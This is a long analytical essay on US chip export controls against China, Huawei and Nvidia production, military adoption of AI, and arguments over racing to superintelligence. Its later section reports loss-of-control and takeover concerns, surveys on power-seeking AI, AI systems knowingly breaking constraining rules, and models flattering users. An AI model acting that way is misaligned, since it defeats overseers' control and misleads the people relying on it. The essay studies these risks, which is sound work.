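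With guaranteed customers, China's chipmakers can afford to invest, which helps the industry in the long run. But having to use whatever chips they make can hold back China's AI developers for now. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model.

### Did scarcity produce efficient models?

DeepSeek is the usual example of controls encouraging efficiency. It trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s and estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments. Because H800s exchange data with each other slowly, DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage the transfers. They would have had less reason to do this with unrestricted chips, so the controls shaped DeepSeek's methods.

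It is much harder to show that scarcity produced the model's overall efficiency. V3 saves computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. Google researchers published an influential version of this technique, called mixture of experts, in 2017. The French company Mistral, which could buy any chip it could afford, released an open-weight mixture-of-experts model a year before V3. A limited budget encourages efficiency in much the same way as an export control, and even rich companies have reason not to waste chips.

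Efficient methods also spread. DeepSeek published its techniques, and American companies could apply them to many more chips. If a method halves the computing power needed for a given model, a company with seven times as many chips as its rival keeps that sevenfold advantage when both use it. Pushing Chinese companies toward efficiency could have narrowed the gap only if they kept their methods secret, or if extra computing power was no longer much use.

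### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that China is roughly four years behind the United States in chipmaking. It compares Huawei and Nvidia by converting each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* also disputes Huang's past claim that China was "nanoseconds behind."

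| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillion low-precision operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Speed of that chip's memory, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

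Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but those chips provide in total less than 4 percent as much computing power. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory speed, where their chips may offer the same value for money. Huawei also connects more chips into a single system, 384 in one design compared with 72 in Nvidia's, which partly makes up for each chip's weakness.

American controls affect both the quality and the quantity of Huawei's chips. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Half of the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 are a version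 that probably uses slower memory instead.

Even these figures overstate what China can make alone. A leading Huawei chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that Huawei got about three million processor dies from TSMC through a Chinese front company, in breach of the controls. Those dies could supply as much computing power as a million H100s, which is more than Epoch expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Epoch also expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile this year, so 2027 will be a better test of Chinese manufacturing.

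Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei's computing output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, even if Huawei made five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of American production, according to the Hudson Institute. China's chip industry can therefore grow quickly and still fall further behind, because Nvidia is growing faster. American officials who feared in 2025 that Huawei had nearly caught up seem to have paid too much attention to its growth.

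### The case that controls work

American companies hold about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race*. Epoch's data support this, with five American companies alone owning 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The gap looks smaller when measured in chips, because American chips are better. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025.

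Chinese developers can use more computing power than the 10 percent figure suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that owns them and leaves smuggled chips out of China's total.

It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from the controls. According to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026), China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls. But a shortage of chips also limits earnings, as when Moonshot had to turn away K3 subscribers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. So the controls did constrain at least some of the best Chinese developers.

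A shortage of chips need not stop Chinese companies from training good models. CSIS argues that China's total supply matters less than whether it can gather enough chips for one leading developer. A country with millions of chips can find the tens of thousands needed for a training run, but it has much less left over for experiments that may fail and for serving customers. This fits China's record fairly well, since its models are only months behind but its companies struggle to meet demand for them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which supports the controls, concludes that they can slow and disrupt China's efforts but not stop them.

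### What happened when Washington relaxed the controls

The H200 decision came close to the test implied by Merton's work, which is to ease the pressure and see what happens. If China wanted its own chips mainly because it could not buy American ones, the offer of a good American chip should have weakened its drive for self-sufficiency.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in July. Beijing was licensing imports case by case. The first chips arrived in August, but most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy, thought to be up to 100,000, had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In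 November, a US rule restricted data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, so both governments were making the chips held abroad harder to use.

AsiaOne reports that by November several large Chinese companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so those 600,000 chips have the computing power of about 600,000 H100s, or about two thirds of what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Beijing was willing to leave them unused even though Chinese companies were short of chips.

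One explanation is that Beijing wants self-sufficiency for its own reasons and would have pursued it without the controls. Another is that three years of controls taught it not to rely on American supplies. SemiAnalysis combines the two, saying that China wants to control every layer of its AI industry and that recent history has made it unwilling to depend on foreign powers. That distrust proved reasonable when Nvidia said on November 17, less than a year after Trump's decision, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. If the controls created the distrust, lifting them may not remove it.

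The episode also means that some of China's shortage is now Beijing's own choice, so American controls can't take all the credit for it.

### The short run and the long run

China's lag in AI models has shrunk since October 2022, which could be because the controls backfired or because Chinese companies could still get powerful US chips. Washington's accusations that DeepSeek and Moonshot used advanced Nvidia chips support the second explanation, as does DeepSeek's purchase of the H800s for V3 while the rules still allowed it. If the accusations are true, the best-known Chinese successes owe little to the domestic chip industry that the controls encouraged. More efficient methods may also have helped narrow the gap, though China would have developed some of them without the controls.

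The controls seem likely to keep China short of computing power for the rest of this decade. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that to only about 11 percent in 2028. It is less certain that having fewer chips will make Chinese models fall further behind American ones, because Chinese companies have stayed close with few chips before.

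After 2030 the forecast is less favourable to the United States. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to get around its lack of advanced lithography. Nvidia expects to do the same two years earlier with better technology, so Huawei may still be behind. But China can stop depending on Nvidia without matching it. Once Chinese chips are good enough, Washington loses a means of pressure, Nvidia permanently loses a large market, and Huawei can offer other countries an alternative.

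The controls therefore look worthwhile to anyone who expects the decisive advances in AI before about 2030, and less so to anyone who expects the competition to last for decades. To judge them more firmly, we would need to know what China would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. Its companies might have overtaken American ones in AI models, or they might have kept buying from Nvidia while Huawei's AI chips remained a minor business. Quite possibly both would have happened, in which case the controls have protected the American lead in models but weakened the American lead in chips.

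### China's own controls

China also restricts exports that the United States needs. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. That September, Washington extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in October, each government suspended its latest measure for a year.

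China used these limits mainly for bargaining, tightening them after American moves and relaxing them in return for concessions. The original American chip controls had the more lasting aim of keeping China from obtaining a capability, although Trump's H200 decision brought them closer to China's approach.

China's limits on rare earths can also backfire, by pushing buyers towards other suppliers. The Pentagon responded to them in July 2025 by agreeing to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteeing it a minimum price. Japan began reducing its dependence after China interrupted its supplies in 2010, but a decade later it still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent. Advanced chips are much harder to make than rare earths are to mine and refine, so China may take longer to replace American technology than Japan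 is taking to replace Chinese rare earths.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), exporters would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

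China's proposal resembles American policy in using licences and security arguments, but it would do much less to hold the other side back. American chip controls withhold something China cannot yet make in large numbers, whereas the United States already has better models than any China could withhold. China seems more concerned with keeping its know-how at home. The closest American equivalent was a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington never enforced. The United States formally abolished that control in November, a month after China proposed its own.

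## Whether a lead in AI models is a military advantage

Export controls may keep American models some months ahead of Chinese ones, but that lead doesn't help the armed forces until they use the models. To benefit militarily, a country has to develop the best model, put it into its forces and then use it to win. Many countries have managed one of these steps and failed at the next.

Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals favored battleships and wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and used carriers to attack. Prussia did not invent the railway, the rifle or the telegraph, but it combined them better than France did and won the war of 1870.

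In Foreign Affairs, Paul Scharre (2026) cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Because opponents were usually so closely matched, Scharre thinks that how armies fight matters more than having the newest weapons. A gap of about six months in AI models looks small by comparison, though AI changes more in three years than tanks did.

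### The two costs of adoption

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which he used to predict how fast AI would spread, is also meant to explain who gains from a new way of fighting. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* argues that adopting an innovation takes money and disrupts the armed force that adopts it. The amount of money depends on the price of each weapon and on whether civilian customers help fund its development. The disruption is greatest when the innovation changes what a force regards as its main task or threatens the people who run it, such as the fighter pilots who dominate an air force.

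| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Spreads to nearly everyone, and nobody keeps an advantage for long. Example: simple attack drones | Favours forces willing to change, even fairly poor ones. Example: drone swarms |
| **Expensive** | Favours rich countries, including the current leader. Example: stealth aircraft | Few countries succeed, and those that do stay ahead for a long time. Example: aircraft carriers |

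Classifying some of these examples is a matter of judgment, but carriers are a clear case. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018, Horowitz thought China was only starting to become competent at it after twenty years of work.

An army can get a good AI model without training one, by paying a company for access or downloading an open-weight model. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was with stealth, and adoption depends heavily on how much each use of AI disrupts the organisation. The Pentagon adopted Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, fairly easily because it did not threaten any high-status job. But the Pentagon declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Carriers have limited deck space, so each combat drone would have displaced a crewed fighter. Scharre says the navy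 settled for drones that refuel fighters instead of replacing them.

The theory is better at explaining the past than at forecasting, because it is hard to measure how well an organisation can change until it has tried. Also, Horowitz developed the theory for finished innovations such as carrier warfare, but he compares AI to the combustion engine, which was used in many different weapons.

### Ding on adoption

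The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, one with uses in nearly every industry. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), Ding says that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse" to the people who could use them. General-purpose technologies take decades to diffuse, so the country that spreads one most widely can gain more than the country that invented it.

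Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, thinks China is weak at adopting AI widely, and points to its limited adoption of earlier information technology. For example, many Chinese companies still do not use cloud computing, which they would need to run some AI models. But that essay came out before China set its AI Plus targets in August 2025. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding says it is too early to tell how well China will adopt AI at scale, including in its military.

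The argument also applies only loosely to war. Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that the argument was mainly about economic growth and was less relevant to other ways AI could affect national security. A richer economy can eventually pay for stronger forces, but a war over Taiwan might come long before then. *Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, uses the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly.

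### How far each side has got

The Pentagon has made the most progress with software. It has given three million military and civilian staff access to large language models, and more than a million have used them, according to Scharre. That is quick adoption for such a large organisation, but the figure includes anyone who tried a chatbot once. Scharre wants the Pentagon to publish the number of monthly users, the amount of text its models process and the computing power it has available, as it already publishes figures for ships and aircraft.

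The war between the United States and Iran in early 2026 was probably the first in which a military made significant use of large language models. The models were part of the Maven Smart System, and American planners used them to rank targets and put together strikes, often while aircraft were already in the air.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful use", but the company wanted to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to *US AI arms race*, a summary of New York Times reporting, the Air Force then told several large contractors in mid-July 2026 to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by September 1. About a month later it told them that they did not have to do so immediately. During the dispute, the National Security Agency (NSA) was testing Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in American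 military networks and in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. *US AI arms race* (2026) quotes a former official who likened giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

The US had the best models but was ordering some of its suppliers to remove them. The practical damage may be small, since the Pentagon also has agreements with other AI firms and can switch between models. But the dispute has also turned some engineers against military work. Over 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting limits like Anthropic's, and in April more than 600 at Google asked their company to stay out of all classified work.

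The United States is much further behind in cheap drones. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly, but it produced only hundreds. The army is now buying 50,000 drones, and the Pentagon has committed over $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 per drone, to produce 340,000 by 2027. Ukraine makes four million a year. Small drones grew out of the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. American forces avoid depending on Chinese equipment, so they pay more for American drones, and even those often contain Chinese parts.

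China has the factories, but outsiders know less about its military's use of AI. The short deadlines in its 2023 and 2024 procurement notices suggest that it wants quick delivery, but they don't show that the results reached fighting units. The military's ability to reorganise is also doubtful. In May 2026 two former defence ministers received death sentences for corruption, and officers sometimes owe their promotion to bribes or personal loyalty. In Lindsay's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz worries that governments which distrust their own people will be more eager to replace those people with AI. Such a government might adopt AI faster than the United States but use it less carefully.

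### A six-month lead in the field

Suppose American companies release a model six months before Chinese companies can match it, and the Pentagon takes 18 months to put it into service. If the Chinese armed forces also take 18 months to field their equivalent, the United States keeps its six-month lead. If they take only 12, both systems enter service at the same time.

The lead in the field equals the lead in models, plus the rival's fielding time, minus one's own.

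| American fielding time | Chinese fielding time | American system in service | Chinese system in service | Lead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 18 months | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months, United States |
| 18 months | 12 months | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
| 18 months | 9 months | Month 18 | Month 15 | 3 months, China |
| 12 months | 12 months | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months, United States |

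The same is true if both countries keep replacing their models. American forces would always be using American models from 18 months ago, and Chinese forces would be using equally good Chinese models from 12 months ago. The United States could therefore stay six months ahead in every published comparison without its forces ever having better models than China's.

Fielding AI models three months sooner helps the US military as much as extending the US lead in models by three months. It may also be easier, because the Pentagon controls its own procurement but not Chinese laboratories.

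Small percentage differences in fielding time matter more for slower projects. If a weapon takes five years to build, a country that needs 10 percent less time gains six months, enough to cancel the American lead in models. Eighteen months is also optimistic for American hardware. The military fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half after Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made them a priority in 2007, but this was during two wars, after years of delay, and with a technology it understood.

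Donald Rumsfeld's attempt in the 2000s to replace heavy American ground forces with precision weapons, stealth and autonomous systems shows the risk of longer projects. *The Arsenal of Democracy* judges that he was largely right about the technology, but that important programmes arrived years late and far over budget. Nearly two decades passed before the forces began to benefit, and by then China was adopting the same solutions.

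A military can deploy new software much faster if it already has the equipment. Horowitz points out that an autonomous version of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that people now fly remotely, would look the same. A force with many suitable drones could install a new model as soon as testing was finished. China's manufacturing would therefore help it benefit from new models, even if American companies developed them first. The United States is better placed in hacking, where a model can be most of the weapon. The NSA could start testing Mythos without waiting for new equipment.

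### Drones, AI and the war with Iran

Scharre argues that drones and AI will not give the United States the kind of lead it had with stealth. Horowitz's theory suggests this is because high cost and purely military use kept stealth from spreading, and cheap drones have neither. AI models are expensive to develop, but companies develop them for customers worldwide, and Scharre expects China's military to have models as good as today's American ones within months.

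Scharre's main evidence about drones and missiles is the war with Iran, which lasted 39 days from February 28. American forces controlled the skies and carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including a $300 million E-3 early-warning plane, which left the United States with only 15 E-3s. When he wrote, the Iranian government was still in power and controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

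Defending against this was expensive. The table shows how many dollars the defender spends on interceptors for every dollar the attacker spends on the Shahed, Iran's best-known attack drone, assuming each interceptor destroys one drone. Scharre gives two estimates of the drone's price.

| Interceptor | Price | If the drone costs $35,000 | If the drone costs $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patriot** | $4 million | $114 | $571 |
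| **Coyote** | $125,000 | $3.60 | $18 |
| **Merops** | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.10 |

These ratios overstate the defender's disadvantage, because a $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a $300 million aircraft. The shortage of interceptors is more worrying. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles in the war and between 50 and 80 percent of its interceptors for THAAD, another missile-defence system, and replacing them will take years.

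The war supports Scharre's argument about cheap weapons better than his argument about AI. It shows that a much weaker country can hurt American forces, although missiles, a much older technology than drones, damaged the E-3 and five refuelling planes he lists. It does not show what happens when both sides have good AI models. Horowitz told Lindsay that cheap precision weapons do not need models like those behind ChatGPT, and Ukraine has used such weapons without them.

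The war also shows that a country can adopt AI and still not win. The United States used advanced models in its planning, but *The Short-War Illusion* (Curlee, 2026) argues that the country won every battle but lost the war. US aims were partly political, though, and faster targeting could not make the Iranian government fall.

Scharre still thinks American technology policy can help. He wants tighter chip controls because running models takes a lot of computing power. If two armies had equally good models, the one with more chips could use them for many more tasks at once. He also thinks that if American companies hold back their most dangerous models, a three-month lead might grow to 18 months. In the example above, where the Pentagon is six months slower than China, American forces would then be a year ahead in the field. So a lead in chips may be worth more to the armed forces than a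 short lead in models, and it is much harder for China to copy.

### Is China really catching up?

A week after Scharre's essay, Foreign Affairs published a much more reassuring one by Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific and was Obama's first director of national intelligence. Blair argues that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. Domino Theory quotes his claim that in Pentagon war games that included both sides' secret weapons, China was "consistently thwarted". He attributes Chinese victories in some think tanks' games to slow American responses and overestimates of China's missiles.

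Blair is also unimpressed by China's armed forces. He thinks corruption has wasted some of their money, and that many of the generals he has met know very little about naval warfare. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Tidligere amerikansk etterretningstopp advarer mot vestlig Kina-hysteri*, his lesson from Iran is nearly the opposite of Scharre's. American warships spent weeks within range of Iranian missiles without being hit, even though China and Russia tried to help Iran track them. He asks how well China's own missiles would do.

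Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity* reports Blair's view that military technology now favours Taiwan and the United States. This can be reconciled with Scharre's view. If cheap drones and missiles make it harder for any large force to approach an enemy coast, American forces lose some of their freedom to attack and could become less dominant, but Taiwan also becomes harder to invade.

*The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026), published in August by a retired submarine officer, is the strongest reply to Blair. Shugart accepts that an invasion would be extremely difficult but thinks Blair overlooks much of what China has built. China has adapted civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, so its naval transports are only part of the force it could send. It has also built more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters in about a decade, while the US Air Force built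 22 in the region. Taiwan's president has proposed making about 200,000 drones over five years, which is ten days' output at the rate Ukraine plans for 2026. And Iran is a far weaker opponent than China.

Shugart is more convincing than Blair about what the public evidence can prove. Nobody outside government can check the secret Pentagon war games that Blair cites, and Blair dates them only to the past decade, during which Chinese forces changed a great deal. But Shugart claims only that China might succeed. *The Arsenal of Democracy* takes a position between them. It reports that in the best public war games the United States would probably win a large war with China, with significant losses, but that its margin is shrinking because it cannot produce enough of its good weapons.

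Shugart writes about ferries, concrete, missiles and the number of drones, and never mentions AI. A better AI model would not make up for a shortage of any of these. If the US government put most of its effort into models, it could keep its lead in AI and still become weaker around Taiwan.

Blair thinks exaggerated accounts of Chinese strength undermine deterrence, since Beijing might come to believe them. Fear of China could therefore harm the United States even if China did nothing to speed up its own programmes. Shugart agrees that exaggeration could make one side fatalistic or the other overconfident, but warns that playing down the danger could leave the armed forces without the money they need.

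### Fielding before testing is finished

A government that fears falling behind may also put AI into service before it is ready. The risk is particularly high just after a new ability appears, because commanders know what the system can do but not yet how it fails. In a 2018 RAND report on AI and nuclear war, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn described experts' fears that governments would feel pressure to use AI before it was mature. An enemy might also make a catastrophic mistake because it overestimated the AI.

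The earlier example shows where the pressure to cut testing comes from. With fielding times of 18 and 12 months, neither side is ahead. If the Pentagon cuts three months of testing, it gains a three-month lead. If China then does the same, the lead disappears, and both militaries field systems they have tested less.

Armed forces have put other systems into service early. The United States began installing missile-defence interceptors in Alaska in July 2004, before it had finished testing them, because it feared an attack by a country such as North Korea. In the next two tests, the interceptor never left the ground. Russia also deployed its Uran-9 robotic tank early, and its operators kept losing control of it in Syria. Neither case shows that a country rushed because it feared a rival's AI. The Uran-9 is the closer example because it was a military robot, but Russia was using Syria partly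 as a testing ground.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts pressure on people to move quickly. It created a "barrier removal board", which meets monthly and can waive restrictions that Congress did not impose. Some of those restrictions are probably pointless paperwork, but others may exist because someone found a real danger. Scharre welcomes the board but says that speed alone will not be enough, because current models produce made-up facts and tend to give answers that users want to hear.

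Delays in fielding equipment can also be dangerous. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for enough armoured vehicles to protect them from roadside bombs. But tests are a less reliable guide for a language model than for an armoured vehicle, which will probably survive an explosion on a road if it has survived a similar one on a test range. A model that does well on a thousand practice targets may still fail on the next one, especially if an enemy is trying to fool it.

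## The argument that racing to superintelligence defeats itself

A six-month lead in AI models is of little use to an army that takes 18 months to put a new model into service. But some Americans who want to race expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a military advantage that no rival could ever overcome. If they are right, even a short lead could permanently decide the competition.

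The reasoning depends on AI taking over AI research. Suppose the leading country reaches that point six months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made five years' progress at the old speed. The gap would be smaller if the rival copied the leader's advances or if chips for experiments were scarce.

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei on an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would permanently keep the kind of advantage they had after the Soviet Union fell. The loser's disadvantage would be permanent too. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian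 think tank, describes the period of monopoly as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser". A government that believes this will take risks that it would not take for a small improvement in targeting software.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this belief for the sake of argument and conclude that it is a reason not to race. They start from two premises that they think any argument for racing needs.

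1. **Superintelligence is decisive.** The first state to build it could defeat any other. For this to be true, superintelligence must arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and it must be able to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. **States put survival first.** They also understand what superintelligence could do.

A Chinese government that fits the second premise would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could attack the project, steal from it or try to win the race itself. An attack would have to come before the system worked. China might limit it to hacking, missile strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even a few small nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would not respond with all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military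 conflict.

They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to beat. The United States might hide its own project, but Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which cost about $30 billion in today's money. Investors have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for Stargate, a single American data-centre venture. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could risk stopping to make its system safe.

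Even if the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control the superintelligence it had built. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its maker if it stopped obeying instructions. The sudden leap in the first premise would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and competition would draw researchers away from that work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also point to recent cases of AI systems knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them.

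The remaining danger is to American democracy. A company, project leader or group of security officials that controlled a decisive weapon would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the army as over China. A race would increase this danger because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

This last point is the weakest reason not to race. A government might reasonably prefer a danger to its own democracy to near-certain domination by a foreign dictatorship, and a slow, open project could also end with a few people in control. But the point still undermines the most popular argument for racing, that an American victory would keep liberal democracy safe.

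Rendall and colleagues argue that, besides risking war and loss of control, the United States could lose the race. At most one country can win, and the favourite leads by only a few months.

Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence. They say the United States can pursue a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence, so even if they are right, their argument is no reason to abandon chip controls or military software.

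### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma.

In the paper's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 2, and the rival gets 0. Those last two numbers must be the wrong way round, because they would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, and there would be no dilemma. With the numbers swapped, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. In the earlier example of a security dilemma, the threshold was two in three.

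These payoffs are invented, however, so they can't show which game the two countries are in. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out what determines the game. In their model, two countries each choose between careful and hurried development, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If only one country hurries, the careful one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either hurries, the added danger of disaster lowers both countries' expected payoffs by *c*.

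A country that hurries while its rival is careful raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*. It therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, but if *c* is larger, mutual caution is stable once both sides have chosen it. The values in the table are invented, with *x* at 0.2 and *c* at 20.

| Value of coming first | Value of coming second | Gain from hurrying | Which game it is |
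|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | 20 | 24 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | 70 | 9 | Trust dilemma |

The belief that superintelligence is decisive gives leaders more reason to fear a loss of control, as Katzke and Futerman say, but it also gives them more reason to fear coming second, which increases the temptation to hurry. Their premises lead to a trust dilemma only if leaders also believe that the shared danger outweighs what they would gain by getting ahead.

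*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, compares a race with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to estimate roughly how likely disaster must be for restraint to be stable. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. If disaster is only as bad as victory is good, the chance has to be 50 percent. One reader objected that an ageing leader who hoped AI would offer a much longer life might value victory very highly. The post's author doubted that government officials think this way, though the heads of AI companies might.

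Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a race already under way. If the rival is going to build a dangerous system anyway, the other side faces the same catastrophe whether it races or waits. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect its decision, and only the prize for winning does. As a result, both sides race even when they expect the outcome to do them more harm than good. Tan thinks smaller disasters along the way would not stop them.

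Like Tan, Abraham and colleagues find that once one country has hurried, both bear the cost *c*, and the other country gains nothing by being careful. The main difference is that Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that have not yet committed themselves. In Tan's result, the cost cancels completely only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger and slowing down would not persuade the rival to slow down as well. Otherwise, the size of the catastrophe still matters.

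Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case where a state races. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not, which would be just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would accept the 10 percent risk, and would hold back only if it could lower its estimate of the Chinese risk below 10 percent. A trust dilemma can therefore still end in a race, even when both governments would have preferred to avoid one.

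### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

All of this assumes that superintelligence would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities without first defeating the other's army. To escape that threat, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, or stop every weapon that survived.

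A successful first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Suppose it had 200 targets and a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them would be about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per target, it would be 82 percent, leaving nearly one chance in five that something survived to hit an American city. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so a president would have no good way of knowing which success rate per target to expect.

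Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The rival could add decoys, or missiles that change course at random. If these failed, it could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the other country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. It could also disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from other networks to protect them from hacking. It could do most of this without superintelligence of its own.

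Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't necessarily unlikely just because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans would defeat them. This is a good reason not to be too sure of Fearon's conclusion, but not a reason to expect any particular weapon. Fearon admits to having no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. Short of that, Fearon's argument seems sound for anything that armies would have to build and use in the physical world.

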